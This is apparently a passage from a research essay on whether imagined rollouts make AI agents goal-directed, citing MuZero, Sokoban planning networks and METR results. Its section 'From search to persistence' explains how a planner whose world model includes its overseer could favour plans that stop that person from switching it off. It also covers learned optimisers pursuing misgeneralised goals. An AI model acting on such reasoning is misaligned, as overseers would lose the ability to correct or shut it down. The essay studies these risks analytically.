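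A more elaborate agent keeps estimating which screen is currently more rewarding and has a fixed response for each possibility. Its behaviour is very hard to distinguish from a planner's. On a version of the task with larger differences between good and bad choices, the agent did about as well as a planner, which won 65 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a simple model-free learner.

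Akam and colleagues don't think this undermines most of the human results. The rules only become apparent after the better screen has changed many times, and people in these studies usually play about 200 rounds after the experimenter has explained how the task works. The worry is greater for laboratory animals, which train for much longer. One remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to the other screen, as in the task described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A fixed rule linking the location of the last reward to the next choice stops working when the transitions reverse, but a planner can update its map and keep planning.

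In Gillan and colleagues' experiments, apparent planning predicted who adapted when told that a container was full. That would be odd if clever habits had produced most of the apparent planning, because an agent with fixed rules about where rewards appear has no reason to change its behaviour after such an announcement, particularly once the results are hidden.

Still, the objection narrows the view, since simulation should matter most when a change is new. If an agent often meets the same few kinds of change, it can learn a response to each and respond flexibly without simulating anything. Akam and colleagues give the example of a commuter who has one good route for rush hour and another for quieter times.

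### From search to persistence

The AI version of the view starts from the same point about novelty. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour, so a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in a bottle is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. PlaNet meets the definition every time it acts, but Dreamer 4's finished policy meets it only if training happened to produce a search procedure inside the network.

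Hubinger and colleagues are mainly interested in that last possibility, and they use a simple model to show when training might favour it. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend all of them on ready-made responses, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation the agent meets. Each situation then receives

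(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that building a search procedure worth 10 bits in each situation uses 400 of them. With 10 situations, ready-made responses get 100 bits each, while the searching agent gets 60 + 10 = 70, so ready-made responses do better. With 100 situations, ready-made responses get only 10 bits each, and the searching agent gets 6 + 10 = 16. Working out what to do on the spot is therefore more useful in more varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also expect that penalising an agent for thinking time would push training back towards ready-made responses.

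An agent that searches can act competently in situations where training taught it no specific response, even if its objective is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nothing in training distinguishes the two. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects.

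How does search lead to persistence? The argument has several steps, and they need different things from the agent.

Search can find new means to an end if the world model covers them, because it scores a plan by its predicted result rather than by how often it has worked before. This is possible even with a modest objective and a short horizon, as when the planner turns right at the fork on its first visit after the reward changes.

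Search can also produce subgoals. Suppose a locked door blocks the left arm and the key is in a side room. Nobody has rewarded the agent for picking up keys, but in its rollouts only the sequences in which it picks up the key get it through the door, so it fetches the key. The agent needs a model of what keys do to plan this way. It also needs either a horizon that reaches past the key to the reward or a learned value function that already assigns value to having the key.

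When something blocks a route, an agent that plans again from its new position with the same objective will look for another route. Suppose the left end still holds a reward of 4, but the door has no key, and a side passage leads from the fork to the same place in nine moves. The reward is then worth 0.9⁸ × 4 = 1.72, slightly more than the 1.62 on the right, so the agent takes the detour. If the passage were one move longer, the reward would be worth 1.55 and the agent would turn right. A planner that looks only eight moves ahead and has no value function would not find the reward through either passage, so it would turn right in both cases. A planner's persistence therefore depends on its horizon and its discount.

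Safety researchers worry most about the step from planning around obstacles such as doors to planning around people. If an agent's model includes the person who can switch it off, plans in which that person does so may score badly, and search will then favour plans that prevent it. This requires a much broader model than the earlier steps do. When MuZero plays Go, for example, it searches only over moves in the game, so its search tree doesn't include anyone turning off the computer. The agent must also plan far enough ahead for interfering with the person to improve a plan's score.

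An unbounded objective makes the problem worse because more time and resources are always useful. An agent that must put one mug on a table has little left to gain once the mug is there, but an agent that must put out as many mugs as possible always has more to gain. Even the one-mug agent does worse if someone stops it halfway, so a bounded objective is not a complete safeguard.

So a short-horizon planner with a narrow model can be highly flexible and still pose no threat of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge a gap earlier in the argument. They assume that search gives an agent a coherent objective and think this is reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

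### Coherence theorems

Another argument for goal-directedness is based on the consistency of an agent's preferences, whatever mechanism produces its choices. Suppose an agent will pay one cent for each of three swaps: a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. A trader can repeat this cycle, taking three cents each time and leaving the agent with the fruit it started with. Coherence theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, which rule out such cycles, chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The argument is that advanced AI systems will presumably avoid such obvious losses, so they will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

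The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the last step doesn't follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the reason, which is that whatever an agent does, some utility function gives that exact history a higher value than any other. For example, an agent that turns left on odd days and right on even days, ignoring the rewards, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that pattern and 0 to everything else. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then knowing that an agent maximises one doesn't tell us whether it has a goal in the ordinary sense.

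Shah is right about the theorems. Even a critical response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments show a pressure towards goal-directedness, not a logical guarantee of it. Training may supply some of that pressure. If designers reward an agent for what it achieves, it gets less reward when it wanders in circles, so training will tend to remove the habit even if some contrived utility function could describe it well.

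The view that simulation makes an agent goal-directed doesn't depend on the theorems. It relies on an objective that the agent actually uses to compare imagined outcomes, not one an observer could make up afterwards to fit its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction when they point out that a bottle cap trivially "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

But Shah's point does reveal a further assumption. Search looks like pursuing a goal in the world only if the objective rewards states of the world. A planner whose reward model instead rewarded it for alternating between left and right would plan carefully to alternate.

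### What to expect if the view is right

The view predicts that an agent that runs rollouts before acting will change course as soon as its reward model or its map changes, and that it will lose this flexibility if only the rollouts are switched off. Its advantage over a trained policy should be largest for changes unlike any in training, since a policy can learn responses to familiar ones. If agents without rollouts adapt just as quickly to new kinds of change, the view is wrong that flexibility requires rollouts.

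The view also predicts coherence, meaning that a single objective should account for a planner's choices in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, because every search uses the same objective. The planner's mistakes should also form a pattern. An agent that seeks red things should go to them in maze after maze, while an agent with a collection of separate learned responses might do something different in each. This prediction is less certain than the one about flexibility because it depends on the assumption that Hubinger and colleagues leave open.

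A planner should pursue a goal persistently by trying another route when one closes, and it should give up once the outcome is no longer worth the effort. An overtrained rat also persists in a sense, but it repeats one action and continues even after it has stopped wanting the food. Giving a planner a longer horizon or a broader model should make it accept longer detours and get around more kinds of obstacles, while a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may be no more persistent than an agent acting from habit.

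## The view that goal pursuit is learned and needs no simulation at run time

On the opposing view, training alone can make an agent goal-directed. An agent that has practised in enough different situations learns a policy that moves it toward its goal from almost anywhere, so it can act without imagining outcomes. Dreamer 4 already plays Minecraft this way. This view is only about how an agent acts after training, so it allows for agents that learn from rollouts.

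### Switching off MuZero's search

During training, MuZero uses search to choose moves, which determine the situations it learns from, and to produce the targets that its policy learns to match. After training, it uses search to choose its moves. Hamrick and colleagues disabled these three uses of search in different combinations on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and the control of three simulated bodies. The table gives the median scores, on a scale where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full version of MuZero.

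| What the agent used search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from looking one step ahead when learning | 46.7 |
| Producing targets for the policy | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of those jobs | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100 |

Search helps MuZero mostly during training. An agent that trained with search but then acted from its policy alone, without rollouts, kept 90 percent of the full MuZero agent's score.

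The searches during training could also be shallow. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two moves, scores hardly changed on most tasks, and the policy stayed reasonably strong even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games, in Ms. Pacman and in one of the control tasks, but made the agent worse at Minipacman.

More search after training did not reliably help either. Trained agents scored 7.4 points higher with their usual amount of search than with none. But raising the amount to 625 passes per move lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over longer rollouts. Replacing that model with a perfect simulator of each task raised the median by only about 2 points.

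Hamrick and colleagues also tried a perfect simulator with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn instead of concentrating on those the policy favours, as MuZero's usual search does. Scores collapsed, even though every imagined outcome was correct. The likely cause is that MuZero's value function had learned from the situations the policy tends to reach, so its estimates were poor for moves the policy rarely makes. A planner at the fork could have the same trouble. Even with a perfect map, if it stops searching one move into an arm it has hardly visited, it still has to guess what that arm is worth.

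If simulation makes agents flexible, search should help most in environments unlike those they trained in. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then testing them on mazes of a different kind. Searching with a learned model raised scores very slightly at up to 125 passes, but lowered them sharply beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

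These results are a problem for the simulation view. The policy and the value function guide the search, so search won't work well in a new setting where they fail. If they do work there, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all, as Hamrick and colleagues point out.

The experiment has important limits. Search after training made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. Each agent learned only one task, and most tasks were fully visible and deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same result). Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much planning.

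As a test of goal-directedness, the experiment has a more serious limit: the new mazes changed the routes but never the value of the food. An agent that kept 90 percent of its score without search might still turn left at the fork for several trips after the reward there had dropped. The experiment shows that rollouts at run time add little when an agent pursues a goal it has practised, but most of the case for rollouts concerns goals that change.

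### A Sokoban agent with no world model

The MuZero agents that acted without search had still learned from search during training. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that had no world model and ran no rollouts, either in training or when acting.

The agent's main test was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of levels and tested the agent on ones it had never seen, so it could not rely on memorised solutions.

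The agent's network has three layers with memory and runs through all three three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. The memory is laid out like the board, with a small set of numbers for each square. The network is otherwise fairly ordinary, and it learned by standard model-free reinforcement learning.

The model-free agent solved 99 percent of the test levels. Guez and colleagues also trained I2A, an older agent with built-in rollouts, which solved 84 percent. Both agents had trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, the model-free agent's success rate fell by only 3.5 percent, whereas I2A's designers had reported a fall of 34 percent. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, but it took much longer. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent of them in ten hours, while a larger version of the model-free network solved 80 percent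 in under 48 minutes.

The agent also solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten moves at the start. It received no new information while it waited, so its network must have been doing useful computation on what it had already seen. Waiting would not improve a stored response to each situation, and it did not help a simpler network with memory.

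Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so their agent may have learned only very good rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained an agent with the same design and looked inside it for a plan.

They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen again. The probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square, and they did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. The network must therefore have done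 most of the computation needed for these predictions, since the probes were too simple to do it.

When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network built the paths in stages, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels it began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the obvious route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

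An internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also edited the patterns. They built levels with a short path and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short path. They also added the pattern for moving in the direction of the long path at the start of that path. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long path.

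| Edit to the network's last layer | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the earlier layers also worked, though less well for boxes, where they succeeded 56 and 73 percent of the time. The plan patterns developed during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting, as we would expect if it used the extra time to improve its plan.

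In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network that predicted the agent's actions about 50 moves ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level. Training had encouraged this habit, which gave the network extra computation steps before the agent had to commit to a course of action.

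Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the method in the network's weights. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold the plan. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square. In one plan channel, for instance, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from one move to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 of the plan channels at random reduced it by 41.3 percent.

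The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend each path by one square at a time. If a box is going to move right from one square, it will be on the next square along, so the path continues there.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which gives another path a chance to form.
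4. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The weights in the second step encode where each move leads, which is part of what a world model does, although nobody trained the network to predict this. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, it could keep longer paths intact and solved a 40 × 40 level.

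They also found that the network's goal differs slightly from the one its designers rewarded. Training charged the agent a small penalty for every move, so it should have preferred short paths to long ones. But the numbers in the plan channels don't reflect a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real case of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory, a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own.

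Such an agent should adapt well to a change of route, because it works out its paths from the board in front of it. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it planned successfully while walls appeared and disappeared. It should adapt less well to a change in what an outcome is worth, because the value of getting a box onto a target is built into the weights, with no separate reward entry to correct. If one target became worth half as much as the others, the agent would presumably keep treating it like the rest until it had more training. At the fork, an agent like this might find its way round a new wall in the left arm at once, and then collect the smaller reward at the end of it.

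We don't know how widely networks learn to plan like this. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a different design. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes planning-like behaviour in model-free agents foraging in a partly visible simulated world with predators and food that runs out. But Sokoban suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

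### What a capable agent must know

A mathematical result applies to many more agents but reveals less about how each one works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, however it was built, must have learned how its environment works if it can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules don't change. A simple goal is to reach some state, perhaps while taking a particular action. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n simple goals that the agent has to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a repair robot's goal might be to carry out ten steps that fix a machine, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

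The agent doesn't need to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. Richens and colleagues call this a regret bound, because regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state. The theorem states that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

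√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose the corridor has a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes, and that the agent's failure rate is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate is within 0.22 of the true probability. At depth 101 it is within 0.07, and at depth 1,001 within 0.02. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

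The proof gives a procedure for calculating the estimate from the agent's choices between two bets. The observer tells the agent to push the door ten times and aim for one of two outcomes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action must show which outcome it is aiming for. With r = 6, it should bet on more than six openings, which has a 65 percent chance of happening. With r = 7, it should bet on at most seven, which has a 62 percent chance. The agent therefore switches bets at 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the door. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state without looking inside the agent or touching the door.

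Agents whose goals all concern only the next state are an exception. Such an agent, if it wants a door open, only needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, not how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals like these. The general result fits with Grimm and colleagues' finding that the more value functions a model has to support, the less it can distort the environment.

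Real agents don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly. An agent might be excellent at most goals of a given depth but fail completely at a few, and even one complete failure makes the guarantee useless. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires the agent to do well only on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven ability by giving a separate guarantee for each transition the agent handles well.

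The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. The resulting theorem has a larger error and requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough.

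Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the best way to achieve the goals in the proof is to choose a bet and then wander at random until the required events have happened, which works because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if the agent also had to be quick.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a truly general agent. Their theorem shows that such an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent runs rollouts or uses the information to plan. An agent that knows the figure 0.7 and some probability theory can choose the right bet about the door without imagining a push. The procedure would work just as well on an agent that stored a ready-made answer to every goal.

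A very general agent can't practically store every answer separately, though. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so even the number of digits in that count grows exponentially. An agent that can handle all these goals has to compute its answers. The theorem doesn't determine whether it uses rollouts, something like the Sokoban network's method, or some other calculation.

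### Language-model agents on long tasks

These experiments use small agents in simple worlds. Language-model agents provide evidence from much longer and more varied tasks. Such an agent typically reads its instructions and the results so far, writes some reasoning, takes an action and sees what happens. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate program that searches through imagined futures.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these agents can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*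 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these results show models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

This is impressive evidence of persistence. To do a week's worth of a programmer's work, an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through many intermediate steps and find another approach when one fails.

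The figures, however, measure how long a person would take to do the tasks, which may be much longer than the agent spends. They are also imprecise, because the test suites contain few very long tasks. Cotra gives the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

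Performance on real work may be much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have released on work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's results were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The kind of task also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

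This pattern suggests one reason why agents can do so well on software without a separate planner. An agent that isn't sure whether a change to a program will work can make the change, run the program and undo the change if it fails. Richens and colleagues recall the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and a computer on which an agent can try things safely comes close to that. A real trial replaces a rollout and avoids model errors. But this works only where trials take little effort, can be judged quickly and are easy to reverse. In Sokoban, trying a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that designs an evaluation may have to wait a long time to find out whether it was any good.

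### Has planning disappeared or moved inside?

A supporter of the simulation view can accept almost all of this evidence and reply that planning has moved inside the network. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The Sokoban agent, perhaps the best-studied example of an agent that pursues a goal without rollouts, appears to meet all three conditions. It was not given a simulator, but it learned part of a transition model, which is stored in its weights.

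However, the Sokoban network's planning differs somewhat from what the simulation view describes. A rollout moves forward from the present through one complete situation after another, whereas the network builds pieces of a path from both ends, and researchers have not found it computing what the whole board would look like ten moves ahead. Whether this counts as simulation is partly a matter of definition. For goal-directedness, it matters more that the agent chooses a path because of where it leads.

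The reply is weaker when applied to the other evidence. Hamrick and colleagues compared scores and didn't look for plans inside MuZero's policy network, so the agents that acted without search may have been planning internally or relying on good habits. The success of language-model agents on long tasks shows that an agent can manage without a separate search procedure, but it doesn't show that these agents never simulate, because they may run informal rollouts in their written reasoning.

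This reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because if every capable agent must be planning internally, no experiment could count against the simulation view. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. A claim of hidden planning should therefore come with evidence beyond good performance. The Sokoban research provides several kinds: the agent performs better when it has time to wait, researchers can read its plan before it acts, and editing the plan changes what it does.

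Accepting the reply also means giving up the separate reward model, like PlaNet's, that the simulation view relied on and that people can correct. When planning develops during training, the goal and the method of reaching it develop together in the same weights. Researchers needed about six years, from the work of Guez and colleagues to the latest study by Taufeeque and colleagues, to work out in detail how one small network plans.

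An agent that learned to plan during training should therefore look for a way round a new wall as quickly as PlaNet would. But if the reward in the left arm drops, it should keep going left until it has had more training, unless rewards also changed during its original training and it learned to check them.

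## The view that simulation can make behaviour less coherent

The third view holds that rollouts can make an agent less coherent, whereas the first two treat them as unnecessary at worst. An agent with a fixed goal may pursue it less consistently if it predicts the future badly or misuses its predictions. MuZero's lower scores with extra search are a hint of this, but an agent can score badly and still be coherent. If it makes the same mistake every time, one goal and one false belief explain all its choices. The view is right only if rollouts make an agent's choices conflict with one another.

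### Compounding error

A rollout feeds each prediction into the next, so one wrong prediction can make all the later ones wrong. Suppose a world model has a 2 percent chance of a wrong prediction at each step, whatever happened before. A ten-step rollout then has an 82 percent chance of containing no errors (0.98¹⁰), and a 50-step rollout has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰). Halving the error rate raises the chance for 50 steps to 61 percent.

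Real rollouts can do better or worse than this. Many errors, such as getting the colour of a wall wrong, don't matter to a plan. But a serious error can put the model in an imagined situation unlike any in its training, where further errors are more likely.

Planners also tend to choose plans that their model overrates, since a rollout can get the highest score either because the plan is good or because the model has overrated it. Suppose there are ten routes, each really worth 2, and the model independently rates each one either 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, with equal probability. Its ratings are right on average, but the planner will choose a route rated 2.5 unless the model underrates all ten, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. With only two routes, the planner would choose an overrated one three times in four. Searching more plans can therefore help a planner find a good one, but it also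 makes the planner more likely to choose a plan because of an error in the model.

How a planner scores rollouts affects how vulnerable it is to errors in its model. The planner in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) can judge a plan by its highest reward at any single step instead of adding up the rewards. With a perfect simulator, the planner stacked three objects 99 percent of the time using this rule, compared with 47 percent when it added up the rewards. With a learned model, however, the same rule can select a plan because of one high reward that the model wrongly predicts. A single wrong prediction has less effect when the planner adds up the rewards.

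Such errors can make an agent incoherent if they vary between decisions. If a model always overrates the left arm, the planner goes left every time, like the planner with the outdated reward model. But the errors may change as the agent moves, or depend on which sequences a random search tries. The plan the agent ranks highest can then change from one decision to the next, even though its goal and surroundings have not.

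### Replanning without commitment

Many planners, such as PlaNet, make a new plan after every action, but this need not make them indecisive. Suppose the arms of the corridor are now two-way and both ends hold a reward of 4. The planner picks left and makes one move. The left reward is now two moves away and worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while the right reward is four moves away and worth 0.729 × 4 = 2.92. An accurate planner needs no extra rule to keep going left, because each move brings its chosen reward closer. It would turn back only if its comparison of the two rewards were off by about 0.68.

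Now suppose each arm is 30 moves long and the discount is 0.99. After one move to the left, the left reward is worth 3.02 and the right 2.96, so an error of 0.06 is enough to send the agent back. Replanning is therefore most likely to cause dithering on long tasks, where a single step makes little difference to the value of finishing.

Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Enter the Void*, tested whether an agent does better if it can keep a plan. They added a planner to Dreamer and trained it to find three boxes in simulated 3D mazes, with a new layout each time. The planner imagines 256 paths and scores each one on predicted reward and the world model's uncertainty about it, so the agent also seeks out places it can learn from. At every step, a separate learned controller sets the probability that the agent replaces its current plan.

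After 200,000 training steps, the agent with this controller finished mazes faster than both a version that had to replan at every step and Dreamer without the planner. The controller still tended to replan too often, so Sundar and colleagues squared the replanning probability it chose, which turned a 50 percent chance into 25 percent.

The evidence comes from only one kind of maze and one kind of agent. The researchers measured how long the agents took, not how many half-finished plans they dropped. Both planners used rollouts, so the comparison is evidence against constant replanning, not against simulation itself.

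Replanning can also hurt an agent that predicts perfectly, because thinking takes time. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. It tested them in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score points by reaching holes that appear and vanish. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. But the bold agents did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had vanished.

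Simulation can make an agent more committed to its plan if the agent uses its predictions to decide when to replan. The planner in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) stores the state it expects after each action. It follows its plan to the end unless the actual state differs enough from the expected one, in which case it replans.

However, this rule can miss a change in the goal's value. Suppose the agent is halfway down the left arm when someone announces that the reward at the end has dropped to 1. Every position still matches the agent's expectations, so it doesn't replan until it reaches the end. To be both committed and flexible, an agent would have to keep checking whether its goal is still worth reaching and whether the route is still open.

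### Misused foresight

Even an accurate world model may not help an agent that doesn't know how to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models choose at each turn whether to take an action or simulate one to see what it would do.

The agents had four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The "world model" was a copy of the environment, so compounding error cannot explain any failures. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over the four tasks.

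| Model | Runs in which it simulated at least once | Success without a world model | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | over 99 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

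Six of the nine models did worse with the world model, and the one that used it most had the largest drop in performance. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When the models answered four sets of questions about images with a video generator as the world model, average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, and GPT-5 never used the generator.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the cases where simulation helped from those where it did harm. Simulation sometimes improved an agent's plan or its understanding of the situation, but on the agent tasks it more often did harm. Agents repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulation's results. They also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured. An agent at the fork that imagines only the left arm will see a reward there and go left, without finding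 out that the right arm is better.

Runs with more simulations failed more often, but this could be because agents simulated more when they were already in trouble. The researchers got stronger evidence by making agents simulate before every action, which lowered average success on all four tasks. Confusion may not explain the whole drop, though, because each simulated move in the study uses up one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer turns left to act.

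The agents had no training in using a simulator either. Liu and colleagues' agents, which learned when to imagine and how far ahead, succeeded more often than agents without a world model. GPT-5 is also more than a year old and was one of only two models in the study that improved, so newer models may handle the tool better. The experiment therefore shows that accurate foresight can make an agent dither if it hasn't been trained to use it, but doesn't rule out that agents can learn to use foresight well.

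### Error-incoherence in written reasoning

Language models usually think ahead in writing, without a separate simulator. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent their mistakes are when they do. They split a model's error into squared bias, which comes from what the model does on average, and variance, which comes from differences between one attempt and the next. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

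variance / (bias² + variance).

For example, suppose two agents attempt a programming task with four tests, and each fails one test per attempt. The first agent always fails the same test, while the second fails one at random. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1, so both agents have an error of 0.25. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent passes each test 75 percent of the time, so its average result on every test is 0.25 short of 1. Its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, the remaining 0.1875 of its error is variance, and its error-incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75.

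Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Errors were less consistent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones but about the same accuracy.

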